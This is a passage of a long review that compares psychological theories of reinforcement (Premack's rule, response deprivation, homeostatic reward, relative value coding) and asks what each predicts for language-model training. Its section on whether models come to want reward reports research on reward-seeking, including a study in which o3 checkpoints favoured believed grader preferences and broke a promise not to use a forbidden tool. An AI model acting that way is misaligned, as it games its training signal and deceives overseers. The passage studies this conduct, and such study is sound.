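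Konarski, Johnson and colleagues (1980), in *Response deprivation and reinforcement in applied settings*, studied this question with first-graders doing seatwork. Their schedules met Premack's condition, the deprivation condition, both or neither, so the two rules sometimes led to opposite predictions for the same children. When the children could freely do either activity, they coloured much more than they did arithmetic. When a schedule left them with less arithmetic than at this baseline, they coloured more to get it, as in the example of the child with ten pages per sum.

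Two further studies tested children in special education. In *Response deprivation, reinforcement, and instrumental academic performance in an EMR classroom* (1982), Whitman, Johnson, Konarski and colleagues gave each of four children one schedule with deprivation and one without, using arithmetic and reading. The instrumental work increased for all four under deprivation and for none without it. In 1985, Konarski and two colleagues paired arithmetic with writing. When the schedule restricted either task, the children did more of the other to gain access to the restricted one.

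These studies were small and came from one research group, but the choice of activities makes them persuasive. Few people would expect arithmetic to be a reward for six-year-olds, so it's hard to argue that the researchers had merely found a universal reinforcer that Premack's measurements had missed. In 1983, Dougher also changed behavior in both directions by giving hospitalized adults with schizophrenia less or more coffee than usual depending on how they behaved. Appropriate remarks increased and obscene ones decreased.

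### Disequilibrium theory

Timberlake later generalized response deprivation into the disequilibrium approach, which treats the free baseline as an equilibrium among the things an individual is motivated to do. A schedule that conflicts with the baseline disturbs this equilibrium, and the individual changes the instrumental response in whichever direction reduces the disturbance. A deficit in the contingent response produces reinforcement, and an excess produces punishment.

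Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan conclude that a response has "no absolute or pairwise value" as a reinforcer. They include "pairwise" to reject Premack's rule, under which the free rates of two activities determined which would reinforce the other. In the disequilibrium approach, the claim that sums reinforce colouring is incomplete until we know how many pages must be coloured to get a sum. Even if the free rates stay the same, the same pair can produce reinforcement, punishment or no effect, depending on that number.

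This also changes the role of pairing. In the law of effect, a reward works by closely following an act. Premack reported in 1965 that thirsty rats did not run more in a wheel when drinking followed running many times by chance, or when a schedule kept running and drinking in their baseline ratio. Premack concluded that the contingent response has to fall below its baseline for reinforcement to occur. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan object that this fall comes after the change in behaviour and so can't have caused it. They attribute the change to the conflict between the schedule and the baseline, which an experimenter can calculate in advance.

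The theory still assumes a fixed baseline for each individual, which is the amount of each activity they prefer. We can tell whether 2 sums in an afternoon are a deprivation only if we know that the child wants about 5. The theory replaces a fixed value for each activity with this preferred amount, and reinforcement depends on how far a schedule pushes the individual from it.

### Where the theory runs into trouble

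It is therefore important to measure the free baseline accurately, but doing so is slow and easy to get wrong. Practitioners often guess it from casual observation. It can also change during the experiment, because rewarding people for an activity sometimes reduces how much they do it freely afterwards. The length of the measurement matters too. Rats do not appear to make up for a shortage over periods much longer than 16 minutes, so a baseline taken over a whole day could suggest a deprivation that has no effect on the rat at the time. In experiments that ran 24 hours a day, human participants worked to store up access to an activity for later, which a comparison of the current session's totals would miss.

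Individuals are also more sensitive to some departures from the baseline than to others. Timberlake and Wozny's rats seemed less sensitive to a shortage of running than to a shortage of drinking. Heth and Warren mention that James Mazur's experiments with rats supported the theory when the schedule's ratio was far above the baseline ratio, but not always when the two were close. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan, who advocate the theory, admit that it sometimes predicts reinforcement where there is none and fails to predict changes that do occur. They expect better models of motivation to fix most of this. They may be right, but if unmeasured sensitivities can be used to explain the theory's failures, researchers need an independent way to measure them.

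Economists would describe the same schedules in terms of demand. The ratio $I/C$ is the price of the contingent response, and the instrumental response is the currency. Raising the price reduces the amount bought, but whether the buyer works more depends on how sharply demand falls and on whether something similar is available for less. In one of Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan's examples, a person must sew more to be allowed to read fiction, but can read non-fiction freely. The schedule deprives the person of fiction, but they may read non-fiction instead of sewing more. Very high prices can also fail to increase work because the buyer gives up. For instance, pigeons' pecking for food can rise and then fall as food becomes scarcer. The deprivation condition marks the price above which work should begin to increase, but predicting how much it will increase and when it will stop requires a demand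 curve.

Another explanation uses behaviour analysts' concept of an establishing operation, which is an event, such as missing a meal, that temporarily makes a consequence more effective as a reinforcer and brings out behaviour that has produced it in the past. On this view, a schedule that restricts sums is an establishing operation because it makes sums more reinforcing for a while. Like disequilibrium theory, this account holds that reinforcing value changes with circumstances. However, the concept doesn't by itself predict how much restriction is enough, whereas the deprivation condition gives a numerical threshold.

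Even the evidence for punishment by excess is mixed. In overcorrection, for example, a child who slams a door must close it quietly ten times. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan attribute the resulting drop in slamming to the excess of door closing. But a 1981 study by Carey and Bucher found that compulsory practice reduced mistakes more when it was related to the mistake. A comparison of amounts can't explain this difference because it treats all excesses alike, so the child is probably also learning how to close a door.

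### A single number that depends on the learner's state

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) show how reinforcement can come from the single-number rewards of reinforcement learning even if nothing has a fixed reinforcing value. They revive Hull's idea that rewards reduce a bodily drive and make it precise enough to use in a learning algorithm.

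They describe an animal's internal state as a list of variables $h_1, \ldots, h_N$, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal value or set point $h_i^*$. The drive is a measure of the distance between the state $H$ and the set point:

$$D(H) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}.$$

The exponents $n$ and $m$ determine how quickly the drive grows with distance. If an outcome changes the state by $K$, its reward is the fall in drive:

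$$r(H,K) = D(H) - D(H+K).$$

Take $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, so that with only one variable the drive is the square of the shortfall. A meal that supplies 4 units then has these rewards:

| Shortfall before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The same meal can be a large reward, a small reward, no reward or a punishment. Its reward also depends on other needs. If the animal in the first row is also 10 units short of water, the meal's reward under the formula is about 35 instead of 64. Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents that produce this effect because strong needs tend to suppress unrelated ones, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

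Each entry in the last column is a scalar reward that a standard learning algorithm can use. The reward is relative because it is calculated from both the food and the animal's state. Relative reinforcement is therefore compatible with scalar reward, as long as the reward can depend on the learner's state.

Keramati and Gutkin's variables are bodily ones, but the same idea reproduces the response-deprivation condition if we let the state be the amounts of two activities and put the set point at the free baseline. In the example of the child, the set point is 20 pages and 5 sums. With ten pages per sum, $x$ pages bring $x/10$ sums, and the squared distance from the set point is

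$$(x-20)^2 + w\left(\frac{x}{10}-5\right)^2,$$

where $w$ is how heavily a missing sum counts compared with an extra page. Each step's reward is a fall in distance, so the total reward for the afternoon is the starting distance minus the final distance. The child gets the most reward by finishing as near the set point as the schedule allows, at

$$x = \frac{20 + 0.5w}{1 + 0.01w}.$$

This is 20.3 pages for $w = 1$ and 35 for $w = 100$, and it approaches 50 as $w$ grows. It is more than 20 for every positive $w$. With two pages per compulsory sum, the same calculation gives fewer than 20 pages for every positive $w$. The baseline and the exchange rate determine the direction of the change, while its size depends on how much the child minds each departure. This may be why the deprivation condition has predicted the direction of changes better than their size.

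For a living animal, it also matters what happens along the way. Without discounting, an animal that starves for a week and then recovers earns the same total reward as one that was never hungry, because every rise in drive cancels a later fall. Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting solves this problem. If a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the drive stays bounded, then rearranging the sum gives

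$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}.$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so maximizing discounted reward is the same as minimizing discounted drive. The animal can pursue rewards one at a time and still keep its body stable.

The evidence for the theory consists mostly of simulations that reproduce earlier experiments, and one of those experiments required a change to the definition of reward. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach. If reward were the actual fall in drive, they should have learned to peck both. Keramati and Gutkin therefore replace $K$ in the reward formula with the animal's estimate of $K$ from taste and smell. Water that the animal can't taste then has an estimated effect of zero, and saccharin is rewarding because the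 animal expects calories from its taste, even though saccharin supplies none.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, discuss extending set points beyond the body. They cite a proposal that people set themselves financial goals that work as set points, so the reward of a sum of money would depend on how far the person was from their goal. This is still speculative. Researchers can check a bodily set point against physiology, but they could adjust a financial goal inferred from a person's choices to fit almost any choice.

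Overeating is a harder case, because people and animals go on eating very palatable food after they have had enough. To model this, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant $T$ to the reward for such food:

$$r(H,K) = D(H) - D(H+K) + T.$$

In the simulations, an agent with access to this food settles above its set point, as intended. $T$ is the same whether the agent is starving or full, so this part of the reward is absolute. The equation can therefore describe a reinforcer that is partly relative and partly absolute. The size of each part for a particular food has to be measured.

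## What each theory predicts for a model trained on comparisons

Theories of animal reinforcement don't apply directly to language models, which don't receive rewards such as candy or time on a pinball machine. But we can restate each theory as a claim about which outputs training makes more likely, and these claims conflict in cases that an experimenter could set up.

### Four accounts of what strengthens an answer

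Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C, each with probability one third. On a scale where 0 is neither good nor bad, A is worth 5 and B is worth 1. Nobody judges C. Training uses A and B once each and adds a tenth of each answer's gain in strength to its logit.

Under the fixed-value account, each answer gains its own value, so A gains 5 and B gains 1. Some formal models of animal learning work this way. *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a rule from evolutionary and economic game theory that keeps a running total of each behaviour's payoffs and subtracts nothing for what the other behaviours earned.

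On the gap account, an answer gains the difference between its value and the average value of the judged answers. With A worth 5 and B worth 1, the average is 3, so A gains 2 and B loses 2. On the rank account, only the order counts, so A gains 1 for winning and B loses 1 for losing, however far apart their values are. The rank account is the closest to Premack's rule, which also used only an order.

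On the restoration account, which comes from response deprivation, an answer gains strength if it restores an activity that a schedule holds below its free level. Suppose A also earns the model a web search, and the model makes five searches a session when free to choose but only two under the schedule. A then gains strength because it restores missing searches, regardless of its score.

An answer can gain strength and still become less likely. On the fixed-value account, the probabilities of A, B and C become 44%, 29% and 27%. B becomes less likely because A gained more strength, and B's own gain is visible only in comparison with C. On the gap account, the probabilities become 40%, 27% and 33%, which leaves B below C. An experiment therefore needs some answers that training leaves alone.

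### Five situations

The table shows the change in strength under each account. These are derivations from the accounts, not published findings.

| Situation | Fixed value | Gap | Rank | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: A 5, B 1 | A +5, B +1 | A +2, B −2 | A +1, B −1 | A gains |
| Every reward rises by 10 | A +15, B +11 | A +2, B −2 | A +1, B −1 | A gains as before |
| Gap widens: B falls to −3 | A +5, B −3 | A +4, B −4 | A +1, B −1 | A gains as before |
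| Alternative changes: D, worth 9, replaces B | A +5, D +9 | A −2, D +2 | A −1, D +1 | As before, unless D also earns searches |
| Searches return to five | As in the starting case | As in the starting case | As in the starting case | A stops gaining |
| Both are bad: A −1, B −5 | A −1, B −5 | A +2, B −2 | A +1, B −1 | A gains as before |

The fixed-value account differs from the others in what it predicts when both rewards shift by the same amount. It predicts that adding 10 to both rewards cuts C's probability to 12%, even though the merits of A and B haven't changed. On the gap account, the shift cancels out, as it does when training subtracts the average reward as a baseline. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) uses such a baseline, averaged over 12 completions, and its rewards include up to 0.5 for correct formatting. If all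 12 completions earn the full 0.5, the baseline cancels it, so the formatting reward can affect what the model learns only while some completions still get the format wrong.

The test works only if training leaves out some possible answers, because adding the same amount to every possible answer's reward doesn't change the average update, even without a baseline.

To separate the fixed-value and gap accounts, a test should widen the gap by lowering B's value. Raising A's value would strengthen A on both accounts, whereas lowering B's value strengthens A only on the gap account, where A's gain doubles from 2 to 4. The rank account predicts no change in A's gain, but only if the judges make no mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better answer wins 73% of comparisons when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3, so its average gain would rise from 0.46 to 0.91 if a win counts as +1 and a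 loss as −1. With fallible judges, rank-based training can therefore look sensitive to gaps because a wider gap produces more wins.

The gap and rank accounts both predict that A loses strength when the better answer D replaces B. An alternative worth 4 would distinguish the two accounts, because A would gain only 0.5 on the gap account but still gain 1 on the rank account. On the restoration account, the new alternative matters only if it provides another way to get searches, as non-fiction did for the person who had to sew before reading fiction.

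When searches return to five a session, only the restoration account predicts that A stops gaining strength. If A then forced the model to search more than it freely would, A should weaken, just as eating punishes a full animal in Keramati and Gutkin's model. A plateau that moved when the free level moved would be better evidence for restoration than a plateau alone, which would not be good evidence because updates shrink anyway as an answer's probability approaches 1, and a KL penalty can stop the rise earlier.

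The case of two bad answers probably matters most in practice. On the gap and rank accounts, training treats scores of −1 and −5 the same as 5 and 1. On the gap account, A rises to 40% and C falls to 33%, even if C is an excellent answer that no judge saw. On the fixed-value account, A falls relative to C, which becomes the most likely answer at 40%. But the fixed-value account requires a true zero, which comparisons don't provide. To provide one, judges would also have to say whether the winner was acceptable.

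### Is the reference model a free baseline?

Ordinary training contains something like the free baseline in the restoration account, though that account seems the strangest of the four for a language model. The reference model gives each output a probability before preference training begins, much as Premack's children played and ate as they liked before he locked anything. The KL penalty then discourages departures from those probabilities in either direction. If every answer earned the same reward, the penalty would make the reference model's probabilities the best policy.

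With one addition, a penalty of this kind would even reproduce the main prediction of response deprivation. Suppose that a free agent spends 40% of its steps writing notes, 20% searching the web and 40% on other things. A schedule then requires four notes for each search, twice the free ratio. Suppose also that a penalty compares the activities the agent actually completes with the free mix. Among the mixes that the schedule allows, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the free mix has the form

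$$p_{\text{notes}} \propto 0.4\,e^{\lambda}, \qquad p_{\text{searches}} \propto 0.2\,e^{-4\lambda}, \qquad p_{\text{other}} \propto 0.4.$$

The schedule's ratio gives $\lambda \approx 0.139$, so the agent would spend about 47% of its steps on notes, 12% on searches and 41% on everything else. Note-writing rises although nobody rewards it. Keeping notes at 40% and cutting searches to 10% would also satisfy the schedule, but that mix has a divergence of 0.042, compared with 0.026 for the best one.

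The ordinary KL penalty doesn't do this, because it compares the probabilities of the text a model produces, not the activities it completes. If the software refused the agent's searches, the agent could keep requesting them as often as before without increasing the KL divergence, and would have no reason to write more notes.

A deeper problem with the analogy is that a score is not an activity. A child who earns a turn at pinball then plays pinball, but a model that receives a score of 5 does nothing with it. Ordinary preference training also doesn't make one activity depend on doing another. The judge compares two answers, the algorithm changes the parameters, and the next prompt arrives regardless of what the model wrote.

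A free baseline in psychology is also an amount of activity over a period, so an individual can fall behind it. A language model's probabilities usually apply to each prompt separately. A model that has told few jokes in its last hundred conversations has no shortage to make up in the next one, unless the prompt includes a record of them. Raising one answer's probability lowers another's because the total is fixed, but this doesn't involve exchanging one activity for another.

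### Agents with activities to exchange

The analogy would be closer for an agent that works through a long session, chooses among several activities and keeps a record of what it has done. An experimenter could measure how much of each activity the agent does when it can choose freely, then make access to one activity depend on doing another. The agent could learn either from the record in its context during the session or through updates to its parameters.

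Tagliabue and Dung (2025) used a similar arrangement in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. They let three Claude models explore four virtual rooms containing letters for the model to answer. One room had letters on topics the model had said it liked, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. Each model had ten sessions of free exploration. In ten others, entering a room cost coins after the fourth letter: 20 for the favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 2 for criticism. In the remaining ten, entering a room earned coins instead: 2 for the favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks and 20 for criticism.

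This gives a free baseline and a set of prices, but the agents received 200 coins at the start of the sessions with costs, so they didn't have to do one activity to pay for another. The models' parameters also stayed fixed. To test response deprivation, an experimenter could make the agent answer letters on its favourite topic to gain access to repetitive ones. Suppose a free agent answered 12 favourite letters and 3 repetitive ones. If it then had to answer six favourite letters for each repetitive one, its usual 12 would leave it one repetitive letter short. The restoration account predicts that it would answer more than 12 favourite letters. Premack's rule predicts no increase, because answering repetitive letters is the less frequent activity. The restoration account's prediction requires the agent to care about getting its usual three repetitive letters, which one might reasonably doubt.

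Some evidence suggests that what models do freely predicts what they choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models write whatever they liked, then constructed questions to elicit similar writing. When models had to choose one of two questions and answer it, nearly all preferred these questions to every other category. This resembles the ranking that Premack measured, but the experiment ended with the choice, so it didn't test whether the preferred questions could reinforce anything. Wang and colleagues also mention that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect.

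Nobody appears to have published a test of response deprivation, or of Premack's rule, on a trained language model. Researchers have adapted other designs from animal learning. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a yoked control, in which two copies of a model play a button game and receive the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depend on its answers. Both copies then learn a new game, which tests whether control over rewards speeds up later learning. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) follows Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats explored a maze before it contained any food. Models that first explored without rewards and then trained with them slightly outperformed models trained with rewards throughout, although one larger model ended up worse on some benchmarks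 than it was before either stage. Neither design holds an activity below its free level, which a test of response deprivation would require.

### Borrowing from animal trainers

Practical advice for borrowing from operant conditioning has also focused on other questions. A neuroscientist with 20 years' experience of training rats and mice proposed several changes to the fine-tuning that makes models follow human values. One is to begin RLHF as soon as a model shows any recognizably good or bad behaviour, because young animals learn more reliably than adults. Another copies the clicker that dog trainers use to mark the moment of a correct action. A person would mark the word or step where the reasoning went right or wrong, instead of rating the whole answer.

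After scolding a puppy for the wrong response, a trainer can show it the right one and repeat the command. The equivalent for a model would be to identify a better continuation at the point of the error and then give the model the same prompt again. This proposal is the most relevant to comparisons because it pairs a bad response with a good one in the same situation.

Other suggestions concern generalization. A dog that learns to sit in a park may not sit at home, so trainers vary everything except the command. Developers could vary the settings and prompts used in fine-tuning. They could also reward the opposite response to a closely related prompt where that response is right. The neuroscientist also worried about extinction, the gradual loss of a behaviour after rewards stop, but this applies poorly to a model whose parameters stay fixed after release, because the absence of reward can't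 change them.

These are suggestions, and their author claims no expertise in fine-tuning. They concern when and where to give feedback, not whether its effect depends on alternatives or free levels, which is the main question of this comparison. They also carry over from animal training the condition that the learner must want the reward, as a dog must want a treat for it to work. That condition may not apply to a language model, because a reward changes the model through an equation whether or not the model wants anything.

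### Does a model come to want reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that in policy-gradient methods, where reward only scales the updates, the model does not automatically pursue reward. Turner also denies that reward expresses how good one outcome is relative to another. If this is right, the fixed-value, gap and rank accounts describe how strongly training changes the model, but do not settle what goals it learns.

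In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an agent for putting trash in a can. The updates strengthen whatever led the agent to recognize and pick up trash. If the agent later learns how the button works, pressing it would reinforce button-pressing, but the agent has no reason to want that unless earlier training had already made it care about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both.

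Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that always accompanies high reward, such as getting the trash into the can. Evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care only about that. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy hold only if the agent tries everything, including things no sensible agent would try.

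Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that a model that understands the world well would tend to earn more reward by doing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first strategy. Steven Byrnes answered that an agent might come to want to complete the task early in training, while this still coincides with earning reward, and then deliberately avoid experiences that would change that goal. Lukas Finnveden thought this less plausible where reward always differs slightly from any other goal, as with human feedback, where a model can almost always do a little better by working out which answer the person will rate highest. Finnveden's point seems the most serious for preference-based training, because human ratings never measure the task perfectly, though Byrnes noted that a slightly higher reward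 need not outweigh everything else that shapes a model.

Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, objected that the paper had already made Turner's main point. It distinguishes the objective used to train a model from any objective the model acquires. Turner replied that calling reward an objective at all obscures how reward works.

A reply in the discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* shows how a policy-gradient method can produce a model that pursues reward. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward, and the experimenter occasionally changes which one. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it after a change until further training updates its parameters. A network with memory that receives its past rewards as input can learn to switch levers after a few failures, even with its parameters frozen.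 REINFORCE could train both networks, but only the second has learned to follow the reward.

Ordinary preference training doesn't show a language model its score, so the model is in some ways more like the first network. But the model has already been trained on text about reward. Turner has since acknowledged overlooking this. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer.

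In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on what they believe about their graders. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while the company's leadership preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference in how much the two copies use list comprehensions measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's.

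This difference tended to grow during training in checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Differences between authorities other than the grader stayed comparatively small. The late checkpoint's honesty, including whether it broke an explicit promise not to use a forbidden tool, also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early checkpoint's did.

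This is evidence against the idea that reward influences a model only through past updates, because a belief about reward changed the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or pursues it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

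## Choices between options learned in different contexts

Psychologists can find out whether someone has learned absolute or relative values by changing the alternatives after learning. The person first learns the values of several options presented in fixed pairs, and then chooses between options from different pairs in a second stage called a transfer test.

Suppose people learn to choose between two options with rewards of 10 and 8, and separately between two others with rewards of 3 and 1. Everyone who learns the task will choose the 10 over the 8 and the 3 over the 1, whether they stored the absolute rewards or only how each option compared with its partner. A choice between the 8 and the 3 distinguishes these two kinds of learner. Those who stored absolute rewards will choose the 8, while those who stored only the comparisons will choose the 3, because it was the better option in its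 pair and the 8 was the worse.

### People who choose the worse option

Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, had people choose between pairs of abstract symbols that each gave a small reward with a fixed probability. After every choice, people saw whether each symbol had given a reward. After 30 or 40 rounds with each pair, the researchers rearranged the pairs without warning. The first choice from a new pair is the most informative, because people have not yet learned anything from that pair.

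| Chance of reward for the two symbols in the test | Chance of reward for their former partners | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 50% and 30% | No preference |
| 70% and 70% | 20% and 50% | The symbol whose partner paid 20% |
| 60% and 80% | 10% and 70% | The 60% symbol |

The first two results come from a group of 30 people and a second group of 24 tested in a brain scanner, and the third comes from a separate group of 21. Confusion from the sudden change might explain the lack of preference in the first row, but it can't explain the other two rows, where people consistently favoured the symbol that had beaten its partner by more, even when it paid less often. Klein and colleagues also checked whether people stuck with symbols they had chosen often before, and found no sign of this in choices between equally good symbols.

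Their explanation is a learner that keeps a single number $V$ for each pair, the expected difference between the chosen and the unchosen outcome, and updates it by

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\left[(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{unchosen}}) - V\right].$$

In the first two experiments, this learner gave people's first choices an average probability of about 62%, compared with about 43% for a learner of absolute values. The brain scans fit the same account. Activity in the striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards, rose when the chosen symbol paid and fell when the other one did. The researchers found no signal that could have updated the absolute values of both symbols, though they note that this kind of scanner could miss a brief one.

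### Reference points and ranges

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) varied the size of the outcomes and whether they were gains or losses. Sixty people learned to choose between the symbols in each of four pairs. In one pair, the better symbol won €1 three times out of four, and the worse symbol one time in four. A second pair had the same probabilities but paid 10 cents. The other two pairs had losses of €1 and 10 cents instead of gains.

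In the transfer test, people chose the better 10-cent symbol in 71% of the choices that included it and the worse €1 symbol in only 41%, even though the €1 symbol was worth 25 cents a round on average and the 10-cent symbol only 7.5. People also chose the better symbol of the 10-cent loss pair, which lost money on average, more often than the worse symbol of the 10-cent gain pair, which made money.

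Bavard and colleagues attribute these reversals to two adjustments. Reference-point centring measures outcomes from a level set by the context, so that losing nothing counts as a gain where losses are common. Range adaptation stretches or shrinks outcomes to fit the spread of what the context offers, so that 10 cents can feel as good as €1 where it is the most one can win. A later version of the model does both in one step. If $r_{\min}(s)$ and $r_{\max}(s)$ are the lowest and highest outcomes in context $s$, the learner replaces each outcome $r$ by

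$$\tilde r = \frac{r - r_{\min}(s)}{r_{\max}(s) - r_{\min}(s)}$$

and then updates the option's stored value $Q$ in the usual way:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(\tilde r - Q).$$

In the opening example, the 10 and the 3 both become 1, and the 8 and the 1 both become 0. A purely range-adapting learner therefore chooses the 3 over the 8.

People fall in between. The model that fitted best in 2018 learned from a weighted average of the relative and absolute outcomes, with a weight $\omega$ on the relative one that averaged about 0.5. To apply this to the 8 and the 3, we also put the absolute amounts on a scale from 0 to 1, with the 1 at the bottom and the 10 at the top. The 8 then has an absolute value of 0.78 and the 3 has 0.22. The learner prefers the 3 whenever $\omega$ is above about 0.36, so someone with a weight of 0.5 would choose it.

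### When relative coding helps

Range adaptation is useful because people choose inconsistently when values are close. Suppose someone picks the better of two options 92% of the time when their stored values differ by 0.5. Under the S-shaped choice rule these models use, that falls to 56% when the values differ by 0.05. In euros, the two €1 symbols differ by 0.5 and the two 10-cent symbols by 0.05. Rescaling gives both pairs a difference of 0.5, so the small-stakes choice becomes as easy as the large-stakes one. Centring solves a similar problem with losses. Someone who avoids a loss receives nothing, so a learner of absolute values gets no positive reward for it.

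Relative valuation hurts performance when options leave their original context. Bavard and colleagues found that people with a higher $\omega$ did better in the 10-cent pairs but worse in the transfer test. Higher weights don't seem to come from inattention, since people who correctly reported that the symbols came in fixed pairs, and how many pairs there were, tended to have them. The weight was also higher in the experiment that sometimes showed people what the unchosen symbol would have paid, and the relative model fit choices better than the absolute one only in the second half of learning.

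A larger experiment by Bavard and two colleagues (2021) shows how information can make the final choice worse. It had eight versions with 100 people each, and Molinaro and Collins reanalysed the data in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023). In the critical test, people chose between a 25% chance of 10 points, which had been the worse option in its pair, and a 75% chance of 1 point, which had been the better one. The first is worth more than three times as much on average, but people chose it only 42% of the time. Relative coding was stronger in the versions that showed both outcomes during learning or presented one pair at a time, although both features make learning easier.

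### An internal reward for reaching the goal

Molinaro and Collins think that people may not be rescaling anything. In their model, people add a reward of their own when they reach their goal, which in these tasks is to pick the best option available:

$$r_{\text{learned}} = \omega\, g + (1-\omega)\, r.$$

Here $r$ is the outcome the experimenter provides, scaled so that the largest is 1, and $g$ is 1 if the person picked the best available option and 0 otherwise. This also explains why someone might take the 3 over the 8, because choosing the 3 used to achieve the goal and choosing the 8 didn't.

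Older data hardly distinguish the two explanations. Two of three earlier data sets favoured the goal model, and the third, from the 2018 experiment, slightly favoured range adaptation. In that experiment the goal model is mathematically the same as the mixed model that Bavard and colleagues had already proposed, so the comparison was only between the goal model and pure range adaptation.

Molinaro and Collins therefore designed an experiment in which the explanations make different predictions. Fifty people learned two sets of three symbols, and in each set the symbols were worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. Sometimes all three symbols in a set were available, and sometimes only two. In the two-symbol choices, the middle symbol of one set always appeared with the 14-point symbol, and that of the other set with the 86-point symbol. Both sets had the same range, so range adaptation gives the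 two middle symbols the same value. But the first was often the best option available, while the second never was. When people had to choose between these two symbols, they chose the first 76% of the time. They also estimated its value at about 56 points and the other's at about 39.

The result replicated in a second group of 55 people. People may have treated each pair of symbols as its own context, in which case the range formula would also favour the first middle symbol, since it would be at the top of its range and the other at the bottom. A control experiment tested this by leaving the unavailable symbol and its outcome on the screen, and gave the same result. This makes the explanation less plausible, although people may still have compared only the symbols they could choose.

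The data from Klein and colleagues also count against range adaptation alone. Every symbol paid either 1 or 0, so rescaling changes nothing, and a range-adapting learner should prefer the 80% symbol to the 60% one. Rewarding the learner for reaching a goal can produce the opposite preference. If the goal is to get a reward when the other symbol pays nothing, the 60% symbol achieves it in 54% of rounds against its 10% partner, while the 80% symbol does so in only 24% of rounds against its 70% partner. A learner that places a weight above 0.4 on this goal would choose the 60% symbol.

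*The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and Palminteri, 2023) covers sets of three options as well as pairs. Molinaro and Collins point out that participants treated the middle option more like the worst one than its payoff would suggest. Range adaptation needs an extra parameter to reproduce this, whereas an all-or-nothing goal reward predicts it directly.

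### Language models reading a record of outcomes

The same test is easy to give to a language model, because a prompt can list the outcomes of earlier rounds. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) described eight slot machines in four pairs, with average payouts of \$15 and \$18, \$21 and \$24, \$27 and \$30, and \$33 and \$36. In each of 30 runs per model, the model made 20 choices between machines in the same pair and then 28 choices covering every possible pairing, with the full record in the prompt each time. Only GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B learned the original pairs well enough for the transfer test to be informative.

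GPT-4 Turbo tended to choose the \$18 machine over the \$21 one, for example, but made such mistakes only when the difference was \$3. Llama's choices in these cases were close to chance. When each line of the record also stated how many dollars more or less one machine had paid than the other, both models became strongly biased, and Llama chose the \$33 machine over the \$18 one in only 6 of 30 runs. Listing every outcome on a separate line removed most of GPT-4 Turbo's bias, but not Llama's. When the researchers asked the models to estimate each machine's payout before choosing, the bias disappeared in both.

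People in a transfer test have to rely on memory, so they may have forgotten the absolute amounts or never stored them. The models, however, had access to every amount when they chose and could use the amounts correctly when asked to, so their bias came from how they used this information.

In a larger study, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), the same researchers gave five such tasks to four models, in 1,200 runs. Stating the comparisons explicitly raised the share of correct choices during learning from 75% to 82% but lowered it in the transfer test from 77% to 73%, the same trade-off seen in people. With explicit comparisons, the models chose the locally better options more often than an ideal agent would in four of the five tasks. When the record listed only the amounts, they did so in two.

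The researchers also fitted a mixed model similar to the one for people. The average weight on relative outcomes was 0.26 with explicit comparisons and 0.13 without, both well below the roughly 0.5 that Bavard and colleagues found in people. These weights are too low to make a learner take the 3 over the 8 in the opening example, but high enough to reverse some closer choices.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024. Newer models often reason at length before answering, so they might estimate the payouts without being asked. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with matched non-reasoning models on 30 items about cognitive biases, and found no evidence that the reasoning models were less biased. None of the items tested relative value, so the result doesn't show whether a current model would pass the slot-machine test.

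### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

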